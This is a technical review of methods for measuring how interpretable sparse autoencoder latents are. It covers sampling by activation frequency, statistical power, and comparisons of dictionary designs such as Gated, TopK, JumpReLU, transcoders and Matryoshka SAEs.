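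Leaving out dead latents is easy to defend because they never fire, but ultra-rare latents are a harder case. Bricken and colleagues think they are an artefact of dictionary training, and Nanda found that nearly all the latents in his ultra-rare cluster detect the same direction, which he could not interpret. But a latent that fires on one token in two million would still fire about 500 times in a billion tokens, and some rare concepts may be worth watching for. Raters could check by scoring a random sample of, say, 30 ultra-rare latents. If none were interpretable, the interpretable share of all ultra-rare latents would probably be below 10 percent.

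Researchers also use different cutoffs for ultra-rare latents. Nanda's cluster lies below one token in 10,000, a cutoff that would exclude the "dashboard" latent described earlier, which fires on about one token in 33,000. Bricken and colleagues found that more of the ultra-rare latents die with longer training, so the share of latents judged interpretable, if it excludes only dead ones, could rise without any latent becoming clearer.

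The scoring procedure can narrow the population further by excluding latents that rarely fire. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus, or 320,000 tokens. The dashboard latent would fire about ten times in that sample, barely enough for a test that needs ten activating texts. They drew 2,000 candidates from Apertus-8B to get about 250 active latents, so their averages describe roughly the most active eighth of the candidates.

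*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discarded any latent that had no activations left once its strongest examples were set aside. It prepared more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 would remain. The final sample size therefore doesn't show that one kind of latent is missing. *ScopeSAE* scored a random sample of 100 latents per method, but drew it from a pool already filtered by activation strength and number of contexts. The paper calls this pool "interpretable features" before GPT-4o has scored any of them.

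### Latents or activations?

Suppose 90 percent of a dictionary's latents are rare, and 80 percent of these are interpretable. The other 10 percent fire 100 times as often, and 40 percent of these are interpretable. The share of latents that are interpretable is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

To find the share of activations that come from interpretable latents, each group has to count in proportion to how often it fires:

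(0.9 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 4.72 / 10.9 ≈ 0.43

Both figures are correct. Someone who picks a latent at random has a 76 percent chance of finding an interpretable one, but someone who picks a random activation, to explain what the model was doing at that point, has only a 43 percent chance. If 50 latents are active on an average token, about 22 of them will be interpretable.

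Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that the average score of uniformly sampled latents can mislead because it does not penalise a dictionary for latents that fire often but are hard to interpret. They tried weighting each latent's score by its frequency, but the weighted score depends on the text used to measure frequency. When they compared dictionaries on chat data, latents that fire often in chats counted for more, which they found made some of the results hard to interpret.

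A latent's frequency is also not the same as its importance. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that uniform sampling may underrepresent the latents that contribute most to the model's behaviour. Weighting by contribution could raise the score, because in the ratings by Marks and colleagues, the latents with the largest effect on a task scored higher than random ones.

### Are frequent latents harder to interpret?

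The example assumes that frequent latents are less interpretable, which is only partly true. Bricken and colleagues plotted the activation densities of the latents in one dictionary and found two clusters, one active on about one token in 10 million and the other on about one in 100,000. Almost all the latents in the more frequent cluster seemed interpretable to them, and almost none in the other did. So among latents this rare, the more frequent ones seemed more interpretable. These were informal impressions, and in larger dictionaries the two clusters often overlap.

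Dense latents, at the other end, fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they tended to be less interpretable, though this tendency was weaker in sparser dictionaries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found many dense latents in GPT-2 dictionaries that allowed 512 active latents per token, and noted that these dictionaries' latents were noticeably harder to interpret. Automated scores for 400 random latents per dictionary only partly reflected this difficulty.

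Random samples usually miss dense latents, which fire on at least a tenth of tokens. These latents made up less than 0.06 percent of each JumpReLU dictionary, or fewer than 79 of 131,072. A random sample of 100 latents would miss them all at least 94 percent of the time, and the 405 human ratings in that study, spread over 81 dictionaries, probably included none. Yet 78 dense latents would account for about 8 or more of the latents active on an average token. With an L0 of 100, that is about 8 percent or more of all activations.

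Some dense latents may only look meaningless. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* sorts them into types, including some that track a token's position and others related to how uncertain the model is about the next token. A rater who sees only short snippets, without their place in the document or the model's predictions, would have little chance of recognising either type. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most such latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction and is never active at the same time. The two may be opposite ends of one scale, which a rater who sees them separately could easily miss.

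Frequent latents also make some tests harder to run. In the study of the protein model Boltz-1, the researchers took each intruder from a protein that supplied none of the latent's examples, but did not check that the latent was inactive there. The latent fired somewhere in the intruder in 5.8 percent of trials, mostly for the densest latents. For one latent, this happened in 22 of 24 trials. Removing these trials hardly changed overall accuracy.

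### When matching picks the wrong latents

The Boltz-1 study also shows that matching latents by how often they fire, though a sensible precaution, can spoil a sample. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) asked whether stable latents are more interpretable. They call a latent stable if dictionaries trained from other random starting points contain nearly the same direction. Because frequency might affect both stability and interpretability, they first compared stable and unstable latents that fired equally often.

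The comparison showed no difference between the two kinds of latent because almost no latent in the high-frequency band it covered was clearly interpretable. Matching by frequency had restricted both groups to that band, since it can use only frequencies at which both kinds are available.

They then drew 50 latents from each of three frequency bins that together covered the 20th to the 60th percentile. Of the 141 that passed a further screen, 17 passed the intruder test. The pass rate was 53 percent for stable latents and 6.5 percent for the others.

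The two results describe different frequency bands, so the second doesn't correct the first. A separate check, which used known biological labels instead of a language model, covered all frequencies. In the 20th to 60th percentiles of each layer, stable latents were 1.72 times as likely as latents in general to match a known concept. In the top fifth, they were no more likely to match one. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that they chose the lower band knowing that stability seemed to help there. The overall pass rate of 12 percent also applies only to that band, with a margin of error from about 8 to 18 percent.

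### How many latents are enough?

For a random sample of n latents, of which a share p are interpretable, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 latents and a share of 76 percent, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 latents. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, since 100 latents represent a million about as well as 4,096.

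The same sample is much worse at estimating the share of activations. In the example above, it would contain only about 10 frequent latents, and those 10 would determine nearly all of the answer. The remedy is stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the latents into groups by activation density, sample each group separately and combine the results:

p̂ = Σₕ Wₕ p̂ₕ, with a margin of 1.96 × √( Σₕ Wₕ² p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ) / nₕ )

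Here p̂ₕ is the interpretable share among the nₕ latents rated in group h. With the same ratings, the formula estimates the 76 percent figure if Wₕ is the group's share of all latents, and the 43 percent figure if Wₕ is its share of all activations.

| Latents rated | Margin for the share of latents | Margin for the share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rare, 10 frequent | ±8 points | ±28 points |
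| 50 rare, 50 frequent | ±10 points | ±12 points |
| 10 rare, 90 frequent | ±22 points | ±10 points |

An even split is only slightly worse for answering the first question and much better for the second. It needs no extra work from raters, because a computer can measure every latent's density in advance. Separate results for each group are also useful in themselves. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well each latent's activity could be predicted from an ordinary text embedding, and reported results by frequency band because both the accuracy of guessing and the number of activating examples depend on frequency.

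With automated scoring, researchers can sometimes avoid sampling latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose scored every latent in two dictionaries of about 32,000, and the average score was 0.72. Scoring every latent removes the sampling error, but researchers still have to decide what score counts as "interpretable". In this case, 75 percent of the latents pass a threshold of 0.62, but only 25 percent pass a threshold of 0.80.

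### More latents or more trials?

A team that can afford a fixed number of answers has to divide them between latents. With n latents and m answers for each, the variance of the average score is

σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nm)

The first term comes from differences between latents, and only rating more latents reduces it. The second depends on the total number of answers, however the team divides them. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the human scores imply a standard deviation of about 22 points between latents and 42 points for a single answer about one latent. With 600 answers, the margins would be:

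| Design | Margin for the average score |
|---|---|
| 20 latents, 30 answers each | ±10 points |
| 60 latents, 10 answers each | ±7 points |
| 600 latents, 1 answer each | ±4 points |

Collecting one answer per latent is best only if a new latent takes no extra effort to prepare. If preparing a latent takes as much effort as collecting c answers, the best number of answers per latent is √c × σ_within / σ_between. With c = 4 and σ_within about twice σ_between, that is about four.

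Colin and colleagues tested this trade-off before their pointing and naming experiments. They collected judgments on 80 neurons of the vision model DINOv2, which averaged 0.5555, then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the data 200 times. The table gives the standard deviation of the resulting averages.

| Simulated study | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their data | 0.029 |
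| 30 neurons, all their data | 0.014 |
| 60 neurons, all their data | 0.006 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 1 trial | 0.038 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 10 trials | 0.028 |
| 80 neurons, 10 images, 1 trial each | 0.008 |

They concluded that the number of units matters more than repetition. The table alone doesn't quite prove this, because the designs don't all cost the same. The figure for 60 neurons is also too favourable, because any 60 of the 80 will include most of the same neurons and have an average close to that of all 80. The published figures fit a standard deviation of about 0.10 between neurons, so the average of 60 neurons sampled from a population of thousands would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Even the average of all 80 would have one of about 0.011.

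That correction strengthens the case for sampling broadly instead of repeating trials. The uncertainty from having only 80 neurons is larger than the 0.008 that remains after one trial on each of ten images, and more trials on the same 80 would not remove it. The last two rows also show that, for the same number of answers, using ten different images is far better than running ten trials on one image.

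The main experiment by Colin and colleagues covered about 6,000 latents from six models. The team excluded dense latents and selected from the rest by their importance in classifying a shared set of images, rather than at random. This left between 545 and 1,305 latents per model. For CLIP, the selected latents make up 7 percent of the dictionary. The scores therefore describe the latents that matter most for classification, as the team intended, rather than the typical latent.

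For a study that counts how many latents pass a threshold, as the Boltz-1 study does, running more trials per latent matters more than testing more latents. If the pass mark on the intruder test is 50 percent, a latent with a true accuracy of 40 percent would pass by luck 37 percent of the time with 10 trials, but only about 12 percent of the time with 42, the median in that study.

### Which examples represent a latent?

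Researchers also sample the activations of a single latent, and they do so in different ways. A latent might fire 10,000 times and have an explanation that fits its weaker activations less well.

| Strength | Activations | Explanation fits |
|---|---|---|
| weak (0 to 2) | 9,000 | 50% |
| medium (2 to 4) | 900 | 85% |
| strong (4 to 6) | 100 | 98% |

If raters see only the strongest examples, the explanation fits 98 percent of them. If they see equal numbers from each of the three steps, it fits 78 percent. If they see a random sample of all activations, it fits 54 percent, because most activations are weak.

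The strongest examples show what activates the latent most strongly. Examples sampled at even steps of activation strength, which Bricken and colleagues used for their interval scores, show whether the meaning holds over the whole range. Randomly sampled activations show how often an alarm based on the latent would be right. If each activation is weighted by its strength, the explanation fits about 60 percent of the weighted total, which is closer to the share of the latent's total contribution that the explanation covers.

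Sampling in even steps and sampling by decile give different results. Each decile holds the same number of activations, so an average over deciles, as in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, estimates the score for random activations. In the example, that score would be 54 percent instead of 78. Two studies could therefore both cover the full activation range and report very different scores for the same latent.

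Using only the strongest examples also favours frequent latents. In a million tokens, a latent with a density of 10 percent fires 100,000 times, so its top 20 examples are the strongest 0.02 percent of its activations. For a latent that fires 40 times, the top 20 are half of its activations. A rater therefore sees the frequent latent only at its clearest, but sees the rare one on much more ordinary text. Ratings of top examples may hide part of the difference between dense latents and the rest. Even the strongest examples can mislead if they all come from one kind of text, as happened with the song neuron in BERT.

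Researchers can show raters mostly informative examples and correct for that selection afterwards. Purely random text would have contained almost no activations, so in their automated test Bricken and colleagues drew half of the 60 text fragments for each latent from across its activation range and the other half at random. They then weighted the results to undo the oversampling, so that the score applied to ordinary text.

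## Do people find some dictionary designs more interpretable than others?

Raters who didn't know which design they were judging have found little difference between the main dictionary designs, but the studies were small enough to miss differences that would matter to someone choosing a dictionary. Even with 405 ratings across three designs, the JumpReLU study could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more between any two of them.

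### How the designs differ

To keep nearly all latents inactive, a standard SAE penalises the sum of the activations, a TopK SAE keeps the K largest, and a JumpReLU SAE applies a learned threshold. Transcoders differ in their task, which is to predict a block's output from its input. The comparisons also include three newer designs:

- A Gated SAE uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how strongly.
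- A BatchTopK SAE is a TopK SAE in which K is an average over many tokens.
- A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation vector without the larger ones.

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all avoid shrinkage, in which the standard L1 penalty makes activations too small. For example, if a latent's correct activation is 1 and the penalty coefficient λ is also 1, the loss for an activation f is (1 − f)² + f. This loss is smallest at f = ½, so training drives the activation to half its correct value. Shrinkage mainly affects how strongly a latent fires, so correcting it does not necessarily make the latent's meaning clearer to a rater.

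### Gated against standard

In the Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and standard dictionaries for the language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Five raters scored 150 latents from Pythia and seven scored 192 from Gemma. The raters answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether a latent was interpretable, and the researchers counted these answers as 2, 1 and 0.

The researchers analysed the ratings in pairs, each made up of a Gated and a standard latent from the same model, layer and site, scored by the same rater. A strict rater or a hard-to-read layer lowers both scores, so taking the difference between them removes much of both effects. It can't remove a rater's preference for one design, and on Pythia there was weak evidence (p = 0.05) that the gap between designs varied from rater to rater.

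They tested the differences with a signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight. Suppose five pairs have differences of 0, 0, +1, −1 and +2, where a plus favours the Gated latent. The version they used ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and then drops the zeros. Here the zeros take ranks 1 and 2, the two differences of size 1 share ranks 3 and 4, so each counts as 3.5, and the difference of 2 has rank 5. The ranks that favour Gated add up to 8.5. If the design made no difference, each remaining difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and three of the eight possible combinations of signs would give a total of at least 8.5. The p-value is therefore 3/8, or 0.375.

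For the 171 real pairs, the mean difference was 0.13 in favour of Gated, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. A difference of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 in every 100 latents moving up one step, for example from "Maybe" to "Yes". The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for Gated. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.12. The result is too weak to show that Gated latents are clearer, but it is fairly good evidence that they are not less clear, because the interval barely reaches zero.

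The average also hides a large difference between sites.

| Site | Mean difference | 90% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

All of the apparent advantage comes from the MLP outputs. That p-value is still only 0.009 after multiplying by three to correct for testing three sites. However, the paper also breaks the results down by layer and by rater, and its test of whether the sites differ gives a p-value of 0.047. The MLP result is therefore promising, but it needs to be confirmed on a new sample of latents.

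### Three designs and 405 ratings

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, all with about 131,000 latents. For each design, they chose the dictionaries with sparsity (L0) closest to 20, 75 and 150 at each of three sites in three layers, which gave 27 dictionaries per design and 81 in total. Five raters each scored one latent from every dictionary, so each design received 135 ratings.

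The raters saw examples from the whole activation range and judged whether each latent was mostly monosemantic. The shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" were similar for all three designs. The same paper also reports automated scores for 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, in which JumpReLU did slightly better than Gated. Scores varied far more within each design than between designs, and with so many latents, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

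### What "no difference" can mean

Suppose 60 percent of latents in each of two designs earn a "Yes". With n independent ratings per design, the standard error of the gap between them is

√( 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n )

For n = 135, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points. A gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant gap, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 standard errors in total. The smallest gap the study could reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 6, or about 17 points.

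| True gap between two designs | Chance of detecting it with 135 ratings each | Ratings per design needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 13% | 1,500 |
| 10 points | 39% | 380 |
| 15 points | 71% | 170 |
| 20 points | 92% | 95 |

A developer would probably care about a gap of 10 percentage points, since in a dictionary of 131,000 latents it would mean about 13,000 more that people can understand. The JumpReLU study would probably have missed a gap that size.

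Pairing the ratings would have made the comparison slightly more sensitive. Each rater scored every design at the same layer, site and sparsity level, so the researchers could have compared matched ratings, as they did in the Gated study. If matched ratings correlated at 0.3, pairing would have reduced the smallest detectable gap from 17 points to 14.

A study can fail to find a difference between two designs without showing that they are equal. To show equality, researchers have to decide in advance on the largest gap that would be too small to matter, such as 5 points, and then find that the whole interval for the gap lies within that limit. If two designs each earned exactly 60 percent "Yes" from 135 ratings, the 90 percent interval would still run from about −10 to +10 points. Bringing it within 5 points would take at least 520 ratings per design, even with no observed gap.

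Both papers describe the designs as similarly interpretable. That is fair if it means that a very large gap is unlikely, but the results don't rule out a gap of 5 or 10 points. Anthropic also doubted that its automated tests could distinguish between the newer designs.

### Transcoders against SAEs

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They shuffled the latents and looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly, without knowing which dictionary the latent came from. A transcoder reads from one site and writes to another, but an SAE has only one site, so they had to choose where to train it. They chose the MLP's input because the transcoder also uses that input to decide when a latent fires.

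| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| maybe | 8 | 8 |
| not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The transcoder's lead of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points. With 50 latents per design, the study had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 23 points or more.

The transcoder and the SAE differed more in the kinds of interpretable latents they had than in the total number. Among the interpretable latents, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE fired on a single token with no evident dependence on context. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3 percent of the time. Excluding those latents, the transcoder had 35 interpretable latents and the SAE had 22. This comparison may matter more than the overall count to someone who wants to know what a model does with context.

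The small blind study of Gemma 2 2B described in the section on neurons points the other way, since most of the transcoder's lead came from superficial patterns. That study used a different model, and its SAE reconstructed the layer's output instead of its input. Each study had only one dictionary of each kind, so we can't tell whether the disagreement comes from the model, the site or the individual dictionaries.

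*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used a language model as the judge and drew examples from ten levels of activation. Explanations of transcoder latents remained more accurate than those of sparse autoencoder latents, even for weak activations. Dunefsky and colleagues could not have seen an advantage at weak activations because they looked only at the examples that activated each latent most strongly.

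### Newer designs

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption, in which a specific latent fires instead of a general one on some of the inputs the general one would otherwise cover. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", because another latent fires on that name instead.

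The Matryoshka loss, apart from a small auxiliary term, is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. In the main experiments, on Gemma 2 2B, m took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct x without help from the rest, so they can't leave "Lily" to a latent that comes later in the list. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The cost was slightly worse reconstruction, with 70 percent of the variance explained instead of 72.

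Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries received similar interpretability scores when GPT-4o-mini rated 1,000 latents per dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues warn that such scores may not capture everything that matters to people and suggest a human study as future work.

An ordinary rating study would probably miss the main benefit of this design, because raters who see only activating texts can't notice absorption. They would also need to see sentences about Lily on which the latent doesn't activate.

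A random sample of 100 latents would contain only about three of the first 2,048, because those make up about 3 percent of the full dictionary. A study of whether Matryoshka training keeps general concepts intact should therefore sample that group separately.

Later human studies have done little to fill this gap. The user study in *C²R* drew its 30 latents from a BatchTopK dictionary and a modified version of it, at five levels of sparsity, but the paper doesn't report separate human scores for the two designs. With only 30 latents across both designs, such scores would have been very imprecise.

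*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a blinded evaluation of 100 random latents from a TopK dictionary and a variant called ASI. Raters scored each latent from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions), and scores did not differ significantly between the two dictionaries. The researchers expected this because their method does not change the architecture. The appendix does not identify the raters. If half the latents came from each dictionary and scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the evaluation could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more.

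### Same sparsity or same accuracy?

The pairs in the Gated study matched on model, layer, site and rater, but not on width or L0. A Gated SAE can take up to 50 percent more computation to train, so the researchers gave the standard dictionaries 50 percent more latents to equalize training computation. That is fair to a developer with a fixed amount of computation, but any difference in ratings could come from either the design or the width.

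Three of the paper's dictionaries for the same MLP output in Pythia-2.8B show why matching is difficult. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 100 percent if the predictions get no worse and 0 percent if they are as bad as when those activations are set to zero.

| Dictionary | Width | L0 | Loss recovered |
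|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 196,608 | 22.0 | 70.7% |
| Gated, similar sparsity | 131,072 | 21.9 | 75.1% |
| Gated, similar accuracy | 131,072 | 12.4 | 70.8% |

The second row compares the designs at equal sparsity, and the third compares them at equal accuracy. If sparser dictionaries are easier to read, people could rate the Gated design about the same as the standard one at equal sparsity but higher at equal accuracy. The comparison at equal accuracy is more relevant to someone who needs a certain accuracy. The JumpReLU study matched its designs by sparsity, so we can't tell from its similar ratings which design people would prefer at equal accuracy.

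Even at similar L0, the average latent in the standard dictionary fires about a third less often than one in the Gated dictionary, because the standard dictionary is 50 percent wider. Width also overstates how many latents are in use when many are dead. For one residual-stream layer, only about 19,000 of a standard dictionary's 196,608 latents ever fired, compared with about 51,000 of 131,072 in a Gated dictionary with similar L0.

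Sparsity may matter less than these examples suggest. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined 88 dictionary configurations while controlling for width, and only 3.4 percent of the correlations between sparsity and its main measure of monosemanticity were significant, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. But this is only one measure, and sparsity could still affect human ratings, especially for dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token.

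### Does a wider dictionary match human concepts better?

Klotz and colleagues studied width using labels that people had already given to photographs, instead of recruiting raters. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, at six widths from 128 to 4,096. One set of photographs shows birds, labelled with attributes such as the colour or pattern of each body part. The other shows everyday scenes, with labels for objects.

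For each labelled concept, the researchers searched for up to three latents that together fire on the right images. The score is

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision measures what share of the images that activate the latents show the concept. Recall, also called sensitivity, measures what share of the images that show the concept activate the latents.

Suppose 50 birds have striped bellies, and the chosen latents fire on 40 of them and on 40 other birds. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and F₁ is about 0.62. A wide dictionary has more latents to choose from, so some can match well by chance. Untrained dictionaries also scored higher as they got wider, and the researchers subtracted the untrained score to correct for this.

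A latent could still match a label for the wrong reason, such as a background that often appears with a certain kind of bird. To check, the team used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, then counted how often the matched latents switched on or off:

score = change for the added attribute − change for the removed attribute

If an edit turns solid breasts into spotted ones, latents for "spotted" should switch on and latents for "solid" should switch off. A net rise of 30 percentage points for "spotted" and a net fall of 20 for "solid" would give 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50.

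For CLIP, the two tests often gave different results as width increased. With TopK dictionaries and bird photographs, the match with labels improved up to a width of 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. With everyday scenes, the match improved for every design until it levelled off, while the response to edits declined in the larger TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. JumpReLU dictionaries declined less, and only at 4,096. Matryoshka dictionaries kept improving up to 2,048 but scored lower overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths as the best compromise.

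Width may not be the direct cause. All the designs except JumpReLU kept 32 latents active per image, so as the width grew from 128 to 4,096, the average density fell from 25 percent to 0.8 percent. The limit of three latents per concept could also disadvantage wide dictionaries if they split a concept among more latents than that. These dictionaries are also tiny compared with those for language models, so the result is weak evidence about whether 16,000 latents are better than a million.

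The study also differs from a rating study because it starts with a list of concepts and checks whether the dictionary covers them, whereas raters start with a latent and try to say what it means. A latent that clearly represents birds on fences doesn't count towards coverage if nobody labelled fences. A wide dictionary could therefore cover the list badly even if people understood most of its latents.

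### Differences that random samples miss

In the JumpReLU study, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had more latents active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated dictionaries did. The 405 ratings probably included none of these very frequent latents, so the human comparison left out one of the clearest known differences between the designs.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* suggests that this omission could affect a ranking. It divided the latents of a set of Pythia dictionaries into quarters by dominance, and the most dominant quarter scored worse than the others. The gap was 9.8 percentage points for BatchTopK and 7.2 for the standard design, but Gated's gap of 1.1 points was not significant. Two designs that look equally interpretable when all latents count equally could therefore differ when the most dominant latents are given more weight.

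The frequent latents are concentrated in the less sparse dictionaries, where there is the least human data. The JumpReLU study had 45 ratings per design at each level of sparsity. If designs differed only in the dictionaries with an L0 near 150, the difference would have had to be about 29 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.
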